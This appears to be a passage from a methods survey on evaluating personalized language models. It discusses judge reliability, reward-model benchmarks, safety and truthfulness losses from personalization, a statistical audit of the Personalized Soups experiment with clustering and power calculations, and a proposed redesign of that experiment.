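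Balepur and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could predict what users liked. They interviewed 21 computer science researchers who were using MyScholarQA, the research assistant mentioned above, which infers a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the profile entries, suggestions and tailored report content. Four judges then predicted whether a user had liked an item, given the same context as the user and six worked examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which is right two-thirds of the time because the test set had two liked items for every disliked one. The test was hard because one of the two liked items was chosen to resemble the disliked one in style. A judge trained for the task might do better.

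The same study shows how a judge can exaggerate the benefit of personalization, because recognizing which suggestions came from a profile is much easier than knowing which ones the user wants. With synthetic users, a Gemini judge that had the user's profile picked the personalized suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. In a pilot with five real users, the users liked both kinds about equally often.

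An annotator's past choices aren't a reliable substitute for a persona either. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, a language model shown those choices did about as well as always guessing the annotator's most common label.

Judges can even reward a pretence of personalization. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a Qwen model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge's average personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. (The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, which can't be right for a score of 0.81.)

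Their benchmark removes this advantage by making preferences arbitrary. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their prompts, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden random table links it to a preference about responses. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive responses in one run and unpersuasive ones in the next. The reward for a response y is

r(u, y) = p₁(u) · J₁(y) + … + pₘ(u) · Jₘ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's score for style j and pⱼ(u) is how much user u wants that style. Because the signs in the table are random, each pⱼ(u) averages zero over many runs. A model with no information about the user can't adjust its responses to the signs, so its expected reward is zero however biased the judge is, and its expected win rate against another such model is 50%. A higher score shows that a method can learn preferences from evidence, but since the preferences are invented, it doesn't show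 that real people would like the responses.

### Reward models on user-specific questions

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built *PersonaFeedback*, a benchmark of 8,298 response pairs for 200 personas expanded from a small set of real profiles. Nine people read each persona and chose the response that was more helpful and better suited to that persona. Some questions were written for the persona, while others came from a general collection of chatbot conversations.

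Seven reward models averaged 70.5% on the user-specific questions and 78.3% on the general ones. Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalized questions, but the ten chat models they tested also scored lower on them, at 74.9% compared with 81.8% on the general ones. Both drops are partly due to difficulty, because 38% of the user-specific pairs are in the hardest of three tiers, compared with 26% of the general pairs. Weighting the tiers equally reduces the best reward model's gap from 6.2 points to 3.9.

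Reward models are most clearly weak on the easy user-specific pairs, most of which compare a tailored response with a more generic one. They averaged 76.6% on these pairs, compared with 88.9% for chat models, while the two groups were almost equal on the hard pairs (66.2% and 66.9%). Reward models thus often preferred a generic answer even when outsiders found the tailored one clearly better. Length may explain some of the difference, since a verbosity score alone predicted the chosen response well on the easy pairs.

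### Explicit criteria

A written list of criteria makes judgments easier to reproduce. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the Qwen judge and the human raters preferred the same answer in 97.5% of the 2,830 pairs, or 99.7% excluding ties. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria.

These figures show that the judge applies the list much as a person would. They don't show that the list captures what the user wants, because the human raters used the same list. Suppose the bored PhD student from the earlier example mainly wanted to know whether boredom is normal, and the list left that out. The judge and the rater could agree perfectly and both choose the answer the student finds less useful.

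Training the raters on the rubric makes agreement even more likely. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) calibrated its human judges on the same rubric it gave the language model before comparing their scores with the model's. In *Puda* (2026), a study of privacy and personalization, eight people's average scores correlated with the model's at only 0.45 to 0.53. *Puda* suggests that the model kept strictly to the criteria while people also relied on implicit context. That context may include things the user cares about.

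The pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* were also designed to be unusually easy to tell apart. On a rubric scored from 0 to 1, human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 0.97 and the rejected answers 0.12, while the judge gave them 0.86 and 0.39. The benchmark then used this judge to compare best-of-16 results whose averages ranged only from 0.18 to 0.23. Agreement on extreme pairs is little evidence that the judge can measure such small differences, especially since it scored the rejected answers much higher than people did.

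To validate the criteria, researchers can ask users to choose between new responses without seeing the criteria, then check how often users pick the response that meets more of them. They should also test how well a general quality score predicts the same choices. If it predicts them equally well, the personal criteria add no predictive value.

### The user's own writing

Comparing a response with the user's own writing needs no description or rubric, but word overlap can reflect the topic more than the person, as with the ROUGE scores for paper titles. *PersonalBench* (2026) uses a language model to judge style in two separate steps so that one answer doesn't influence the other. In one step, the model checks the text for five traits without seeing a sample of the user's writing. In the other, it judges whether the same person could have written the text and the sample.

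People find such comparisons hard too. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), three annotators compared personalized and non-personalized texts with a writer's own work. They gave a decisive answer on only 91, 35 and 43 of 396 items. The writers themselves might do better, and they could also choose which text they would rather use or read.

### How a judge's errors change a win rate

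Suppose users prefer the personalized response in a share w of decided comparisons. A judge agrees with them in a share s of those cases, and in a share t of the cases where they prefer the baseline. The measured win rate is

m = w · s + (1 − w) · (1 − t)

If the judge is 73% accurate whichever response is better, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%. Such errors only make a real advantage harder to see. But if the judge favors anything that looks personalized, it might be right 90% of the time when the personalized response is better and only 50% of the time when the baseline is better. A personalized method with no real advantage, which should win 50% of comparisons, would then appear to win 70%. This judge's overall accuracy is 70%, close to the first judge's 73%, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors can create a false advantage.

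Researchers can estimate s and t by having users judge a sample of the same comparisons, and then solve for the true rate:

w = (m + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

With the biased judge and 100 user judgments of each kind, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, even if the judge scores a huge number of comparisons. Using those 200 user judgments directly would give a standard error of 3.5 points. Correcting a judge this poor is therefore worthwhile only if the same estimates of s and t can be reused for many comparisons, and s and t may change when the methods being compared change.

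*User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) validates a judge at two levels. The language model first rates items that users have already rated, which shows how far its individual ratings are from theirs. The researchers then rank several recommender systems using each set of ratings and compare the rankings. For personalized alignment, the second check would show whether the judge ranks the methods in the same order as users do. GPT-4 and human raters disagreed over Personalized Soups, so this agreement can't be assumed.

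Agreement figures also depend on whether ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalized emotional support, pairs of language-model judges agreed on 66 to 76% of verdicts with ties included, and on 82 to 91% when both judges picked a winner. A paper that leaves ties out should report how many there were.

### The personalization tax

Even a perfect measure of what the user likes would miss some harms, because people can like responses that are wrong or unsafe. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares personalized and generic responses on qualities such as emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing. It finds that personalization makes models more emotionally accommodating, while its effect on their independence of judgment depends on the role the model plays. A user might rate the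 extra validation highly, which would raise the personal score even where the validation did harm.

Personalization can also make responses less relevant. For three of the four models that wrote MyScholarQA's suggestions, the judge rated 82 to 84% of personalized suggestions as consistent with the user's question, compared with 92 to 94% of generic ones.

In their 2025 comparison of eight methods, Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences, and tested it again on RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety. Scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalization tax. The losses were substantial after training on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, but performance stayed largely stable after training on TL;DR.

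The reported losses measure how well reward models rank existing responses, not how deployed policies behave. A policy trained with a strong KL penalty might keep most of its safe behaviour despite a worse reward model, or further optimization might increase the damage. The losses are also measured relative to the model before fine-tuning, so some of them may come from training on new data of any kind. Fine-tuning a pooled model on the same pairs would show how much.

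Spohn and colleagues measured the drawbacks of personalization in models that generate text. The table gives their results for Qwen-3.5-27B in percent, with the published win–loss ratios converted to win rates. One method retrieves example responses from similar users, and another retrieves summaries of those users' preferences. Routing predicts the style a user wants and adds an instruction to the prompt, while the oracle version uses the user's true preference instead of a prediction. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the BBQ questions test for age bias.

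| Method | Personal win rate | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | BBQ (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 51 | 57.5 | 81.0 | 92.9 |
| Retrieved examples | 54 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| Retrieved summaries | 54 | 55.2 | 74.6 | 85.7 |
| Routing | 64 | 53.0 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| Routing, oracle | 74 | 55.0 | 74.8 | 84.7 |

Spohn and colleagues call the losses generally small, but routing loses 10.5 points on TruthfulQA and 14.1 on BBQ. The oracle satisfies users better than ordinary routing and loses less on all three general tests, so a better fit doesn't always mean larger losses. General scores can also rise without a personal gain. On the smaller Llama model, training a user-specific prompt raised the TruthfulQA score by 12.7 points, but the method won only as many personal-preference comparisons as it lost.

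### Reporting both results

Routing is the best practical method by the first column of that table, but the unpersonalized model is best by the other three, so the columns a paper reports can change which method looks best. Retrieved examples are a better choice than retrieved summaries because they satisfy users equally well and reduce general performance less. The choice between retrieved examples and routing depends on how much general performance a developer is willing to give up for a better fit.

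Developers can make that choice explicit, rather than hiding it in the weights of a single score, by setting the largest acceptable loss on each general test before seeing the results. They can then compare personal scores among the methods that stay within those limits. With a limit of 5 points on each test, for example, retrieved examples would be the only personalized method in the table to qualify.

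Every score for a method should come from the same checkpoint and settings. Otherwise a paper could combine the personal score of a strongly personalized version with the safety score of a weakly personalized one. When the strength of personalization is adjustable, researchers can plot the personal score against each general score to show the trade-off, as for multi-objective methods. The plot should include the pooled model trained on the same pairs, because ordinary RLHF can also change safety and reasoning.

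Papers should also report safety for each user, because safety can fall only slightly on average but severely for a few people whose preferences led the model to drop its safeguards.

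## A worked audit of the Personalized Soups experiment

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced the merging method described earlier and claimed that it achieves personalized alignment "compared to strong single-objective baselines". The paper is good to audit because its appendix lists the wins, losses and ties for every pair of methods and every simulated user, so readers can redo the calculations.

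### The design

All six methods start from Tulu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues defined six preferences in three opposed pairs: elementary or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Each simulated user has one preference from each pair, which gives eight users.

| Method | Preference training | Information about the user |
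|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | None |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning on general preferences | None |
| Preference prompting | None | Preferences in the prompt |
| Multi-task training | Supervised, on responses GPT-4 selected for each preference | Preferences in the prompt |
| Prompted-MORL | Reinforcement learning on combinations of preferences | Preferences in the prompt |
| Personalized Soups | Reinforcement learning, one policy per preference | Choice of policies to merge |

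MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The test used 50 prompts, such as "Explain sarcoidosis to me" and "Is a banana a fruit or a herb". GPT-4 compared the responses on one preference at a time, and Jang and colleagues combined its judgments into a win, loss or tie for each user. Eight users and 50 prompts gave 400 results for each pair of methods. Jang and colleagues also recruited 24 crowdworkers, whose counts add up to 240 comparisons per pair of methods, or 30 per user. If a crowdworker answered that both responses were bad, it counted as a tie.

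The RLHF model gives all eight users the same response to a prompt. If that response is simple, it suits the four users who want elementary answers but not the four who want expert ones. The judges scored the same traits that the personalized methods were told to produce, while the RLHF model was given no information about them. The experiment did not test an RLHF model with the user's preferences in its prompt, which is the missing cell in the two-by-two table of baselines.

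These conditions are about as favourable to personalization as an experiment can make them. The P-SOUPS dataset's figures showed that the users disagree on every trait. Their preferences also never change, and the method is given them without having to infer them. A personalized method that worked well should win by a wide margin.

Jang and colleagues also chose each policy's checkpoint by its average reward on the 50 evaluation prompts. They didn't use the judges' verdicts, so this probably inflated the win rates less than choosing by win rate would have. But they selected the personalized policies using rewards close to the test criteria, and the RLHF policy using a reward for general quality. Picking the checkpoint with the highest learned reward also risks picking one that has already over-optimized, for the baseline as much as for the personalized methods. However, the RLHF model wasn't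 obviously broken, since it beat the untrained model by 167 to 134 with GPT-4 as judge and by 101 to 88 with people.

### The wins over RLHF

GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups to RLHF in 168 comparisons, preferred RLHF in 138, and called 94 ties. People preferred Personalized Soups by 102 to 78, with 60 ties. Excluding ties, Personalized Soups won 54.9% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 56.7% of those judged by people.

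If two methods were equally good, each decided comparison would be like a coin toss, and the difference between wins and losses would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of tosses. The test statistic is therefore

z = (wins − losses) / sqrt(wins + losses)

The value of z is 30 / sqrt(306), or about 1.7, for GPT-4 and 24 / sqrt(180), or about 1.8, for people. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when two methods are equally good. Equally good methods would produce gaps at least as large as these about 9% of the time for GPT-4 and 7% for people. The 95% intervals for the win rate run from 49% to 61% for GPT-4 and from 49% to 64% for people. Both results favor the same method, but they aren't independent, because both sets of judges compared the same methods on prompts from the same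 small set.

The other informed methods did better against the same opponent. The next table gives wins and losses against RLHF.

| Method | GPT-4 | z | People | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompting | 199–121 | 4.4 | unclear (see below) | – |
| Multi-task training | 180–115 | 3.8 | 124–63 | 4.5 |
| Prompted-MORL | 171–117 | 3.2 | 102–60 | 3.3 |
| Personalized Soups | 168–138 | 1.7 | 102–78 | 1.8 |

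When GPT-4 compares each method with RLHF, preference prompting has the largest lead and Personalized Soups has the smallest. Preference prompting also takes the least compute, since it only writes the preferences into an untrained model's prompt. So the experiment contains good evidence that knowing the user's preferences helps, but most of it comes from methods other than Personalized Soups. When GPT-4 compares the two methods directly, Personalized Soups beats preference prompting by 176 to 144 (z about 1.8). Both results can hold because two methods' leads over RLHF don't fully determine how they would do against each other.

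With 15 pairs of methods in the table, some differences could also appear significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Chandrahas applied it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant. When the procedure is applied to GPT-4's 15 comparisons here, four results remain significant: preference prompting, multi-task training and Prompted-MORL each beat RLHF, and Personalized Soups beats the untrained model. The comparison of Personalized Soups with RLHF wouldn't need the correction if a paper had named it in advance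 as its main comparison, but z would still be only 1.7.

### Why the intervals should be clustered by prompt

The calculation so far treats GPT-4's 400 comparisons as if each came from a separate prompt, but there are only 50 prompts, each used for eight users. If the RLHF model gives a bad response to the question about sarcoidosis, that response can lose eight times. Those eight losses are evidence of one failure, which might not occur with another set of 50 prompts.

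Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard remedy, which is to treat all the scores from one prompt as a cluster. Clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. MGSM is the closer parallel, because Personalized Soups repeats the same questions for several users.

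When every prompt has the same number of comparisons, the calculation is short. For each prompt i, let

dᵢ = (wins − losses) / 8

counting the personalized method's results over the eight users, so that dᵢ runs from −1 to 1. The average of dᵢ over the 50 prompts estimates the method's advantage, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by sqrt(50). Here the average is 30/400, or 0.075. If the eight verdicts on a prompt have an average correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

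1 + (8 − 1) · ρ

A correlation of 0.1 would reduce z from 1.7 to 1.3, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it to 1.0.

The correlation could also be negative, because the users have opposite tastes. A response from the RLHF model that pleases the elementary users may displease the expert ones, so wins and losses on the same prompt would partly cancel. A correlation of −0.05 would raise z to 2.1 and make the result significant. The appendix gives totals for each user but not for each prompt, so calculating the correlation would require the individual verdicts.

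The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses it by drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the results for each drawn prompt, and repeating this 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap is convenient for win rates that leave out ties, where the number of decided comparisons varies between prompts. With few prompts, its simplest version gives intervals that are too narrow. In a simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95% intervals based on 20 items contained the true difference only 88% of the time.

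The human results are also clustered by crowdworker. Fifteen pairs with 240 comparisons each make 3,600 comparisons, an average of 150 per worker if each comparison had one judge. A worker who always favours longer responses would shift many results in the same direction, so an analysis of the individual verdicts should account for the worker as well as the prompt.

Even without these complications, 50 prompts give an imprecise estimate. In *WordPolo* (2026), which tests language models on word puzzles, one version of Qwen 3 solved 36% of a 50-puzzle subset and 18% of the full 1,500. For the other three models tested on both sets, the difference was within the margin of error.

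### Users who want elementary answers

The results differ widely between users, which the average doesn't show. With GPT-4 as judge, Personalized Soups beats RLHF 100 to 54 (65%) for the four users who want elementary answers and loses 68 to 84 (45%) for the four who want expert ones. This 20-point gap in win rate has a z of about 3.6 if the comparisons are independent. The win rate varies little within the other two pairs of preferences. It is 55% for both concise and informative answers, 53% for friendly ones and 57% for unfriendly ones.

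This split was chosen after looking at the counts, so the z of 3.6 overstates the evidence. Eight users can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and anyone who searches through them will usually find one that looks meaningful. Dividing by one of the three designed traits is less arbitrary than searching all 35, and the gap would remain significant after correcting for three tests. But the pattern is still a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

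Human judges showed the same pattern, preferring the personalized answers to RLHF's by 66 to 30 at the elementary level but RLHF's by 48 to 36 at the expert level. However, the elementary advantage comes from two users, one who wants concise and unfriendly answers (21 to 4) and one who wants informative and friendly ones (26 to 3). For the other six users, the judges preferred RLHF by 71 to 55. GPT-4 found a similar advantage for all four elementary users, so the uneven human results may reflect the habits of the particular workers who judged those responses.

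Every informed method did better against RLHF for elementary users than for expert ones. With GPT-4 as judge, preference prompting won 114–50 for elementary users and 85–71 for expert users, multi-task training won 99–46 and 81–69, and Prompted-MORL won 93–48 and 78–69. Personalized Soups was the only one of the four methods that lost to RLHF for expert users. The gap between the two groups probably arises because the RLHF model's usual answer is already pitched at an educated adult, which leaves less to gain from asking for expertise. These results all involve the same RLHF model and prompts, so they can't confirm one another.

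If the split is real, the overall result depends on the mix of users. The experiment gives elementary and expert users equal weight, but a company's customers may have a different mix. At win rates of 65% and 45%, Personalized Soups would fall behind RLHF overall if fewer than about a quarter of customers wanted elementary answers.

### Two judges and two sets of human results

GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups to Prompted-MORL by 174 to 154, but people preferred Prompted-MORL by 86 to 67. Jang and colleagues report this reversal and describe the two methods as competitive, which is fair because neither result is significant (z is 1.1 and 1.5). The difference between the judges isn't quite significant either (z is about 1.9), so the reversal could be due to chance.

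Ten of the 15 human win rates in the paper's main table also differ from those calculated from the appendix counts. Some differences are small, such as 55.0% against 56.7% for Personalized Soups over RLHF, but others are large enough to affect the conclusions. For example, multi-task training beats RLHF 55.8% of the time in the main table but 66.3% of the time (124 to 63) in the appendix.

In one appendix row, the counts for the eight users add up to 114 wins for RLHF and 66 for preference prompting, but the printed total is 98 to 82 in favor of preference prompting. The main table gives RLHF 52.7%. GPT-4's judgments favored preference prompting by 199 to 121. If the user counts are right, people strongly preferred RLHF instead, but if the printed total is right, they slightly preferred preference prompting too. It isn't possible to tell which figures are right, so the comparison has to be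 left out.

The next table gives each method's average percentage win rate against its five opponents. Where there are two human figures, the first uses the printed total for the disputed row, and the one in brackets uses the sum of the user counts.

| Method | People, main table | People, from appendix counts | GPT-4, from appendix counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 42.4 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
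| RLHF | 46.7 | 42.6 (46.2) | 43.6 |
| Preference prompting | 44.7 | 47.4 (43.8) | 51.7 |
| Multi-task training | 52.2 | 57.5 | 53.6 |
| Prompted-MORL | 58.7 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.3 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

In the main table, Prompted-MORL ranks first in human evaluation and multi-task training ranks third. In the appendix counts, multi-task training ranks first with 57.5%, against 57.2% for Prompted-MORL and 54.2% for Personalized Soups. Its lead over Prompted-MORL is meaningless, because people preferred Prompted-MORL by 94 to 93 in direct comparisons. But the counts undermine the paper's claim that supervised training does worse than the methods based on reinforcement learning. GPT-4's counts don't support that claim for Prompted-MORL either, since they favor multi-task training by 157 to 147. The win rate printed beside them, 48.4%, is Prompted-MORL's share.

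When two methods have been compared directly, their average win rates are a poor way to choose between them. Personalized Soups beat multi-task training 174 to 152 with GPT-4 as the judge and 78 to 65 with human judges, even though multi-task training has the higher average in the human evaluation. That average is higher because multi-task training won by more against the weaker methods. Neither direct result is statistically significant, and multi-task training also had the advantage of learning from the outputs of a larger model, Tulu-30B. It is safest to conclude that the three trained methods are too close to rank.

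These figures come from the October 2023 preprint. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop and kept the claim about strong baselines in the abstract. The human win rates are worth checking against that version before citing them, because the two preprint tables may come from different batches of judgments and a correction could change the order again.

### General helpfulness and the case for merging

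Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which responses it generally preferred, with no mention of the user, and RLHF did best. They describe this as "no free lunch", since RLHF was trained for general quality and the other methods were designed for other goals. Many papers on personalization leave out such a test, which here reveals the trade-off. Multi-task training, Prompted-MORL and Personalized Soups stayed close to the untrained model in general helpfulness, while preference prompting fell well below it. Because preference prompting's large lead over RLHF on the personal criteria came with this loss of general helpfulness, a developer might reasonably prefer Personalized Soups despite its smaller lead.

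The personal criteria don't measure whether an answer is true or makes sense. One example from Personalized Soups, for a user who wants elementary, concise and friendly answers, ends with "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" This ending is concise and friendly but contains a nonsense phrase. A single example can't show whether merging causes such errors more often than other methods do, and the helpfulness result suggests that merged models are not much less helpful than the untrained model.

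The main practical argument for merging is that it reduces the amount of training needed, and the weak win rates don't affect that argument. With k pairs of opposed preferences, there are 2ᵏ combinations but only 2k preferences. Ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations, for which Personalized Soups would need 20 policies. Prompted-MORL trains a single model, but Jang and colleagues trained it on every combination, so adding a preference meant retraining it.

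The Personalized Soups paper tests merging on new preferences by adding two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raises the number of combinations from 8 to 16. Personalized Soups needed two new policies, while Prompted-MORL had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred Personalized Soups in 59.1% of the comparisons that had a winner, up from 53.0% with the original eight combinations. The test had no human judges and no RLHF baseline. It is reasonable evidence that merging handles new preferences at least as well as retraining does, for styles that a developer can name in advance. However, Prompted-MORL may not need training on every combination, since a model trained on half of them might handle the rest.

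### A redesigned experiment

The main comparison should be between Personalized Soups and the RLHF model prompted with the user's preferences. The other three cells of the two-by-two table are worth including as further baselines.

Merging also makes two more controls easy to add. One is to average all six policies and give every user the same result. This model includes all of the personalized training but isn't tailored to any user, so the difference between it and the user's own merged model measures how much choosing the right policies helps. The other is to give each user the model merged for someone with the opposite preferences. If judges don't clearly prefer the right model to the opposite one, the policies haven't learned the traits.

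The researchers should choose checkpoints on a separate set of prompts, using new judgments of both personal fit and general helpfulness instead of the learned reward. They should also specify the main comparison, the elementary and expert split, and the largest acceptable loss in helpfulness before they collect any results.

The number of prompts depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against calculating an experiment's power from the effect it happened to find and then using that to argue that a ranking is true or false. The target should come first. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate w at the usual 5% level, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

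decided comparisons = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / (w − 0.5)²

Detecting a win rate of 55% requires about 785 decided comparisons, and detecting 60% requires about 196. The original experiment had 306 from GPT-4 and 180 from people. By the same formula, it could reliably detect only win rates of at least 58% with the GPT-4 comparisons and 60% with the human ones, even if the comparisons were independent.

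If a quarter of comparisons are ties, as in the original experiment, 785 decided comparisons require about 1,050 in total. With eight users per prompt, the number of prompts is that total divided by eight, corrected for clustering.

| Correlation between verdicts on a prompt | Prompts to detect 55% | Prompts to detect 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 223 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 406 | 102 |
| 1 | 1,047 | 262 |

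A pilot with 50 prompts would give a rough estimate of the correlation. Without a pilot, about 400 prompts is a sensible number for detecting a 55% win rate. That is eight times as many as Jang and colleagues used, but the human effort would be about the same. They collected 3,600 human comparisons across 15 pairs of methods, and 400 prompts with eight users would require 3,200 comparisons for the main pair. GPT-4 or a newer model could judge the remaining pairs, with some human checks.

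More ties would raise these numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge that scored responses from 0 to 100 gave equal scores in 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates. Two well-informed methods may well produce similar responses, and if they tied that often, the plan would need about 900 prompts instead of 400. Asking the judge to compare the two responses directly should produce fewer ties than having it score each one separately.

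Generating several responses per prompt also helps, because it averages out chance differences in wording. In an example by Miller with right-or-wrong answers of varied difficulty, two responses per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. The gain is limited because extra responses to the same 50 prompts can't show how the methods would handle other prompts.

Simulated users are adequate for testing whether a method can follow stated preferences. To find out whether people like the results, the researchers would have to recruit users who bring their own prompts and judge the responses themselves. The comparisons would then be clustered by person. If each participant makes 20 comparisons and verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 3,040 comparisons from 152 people.
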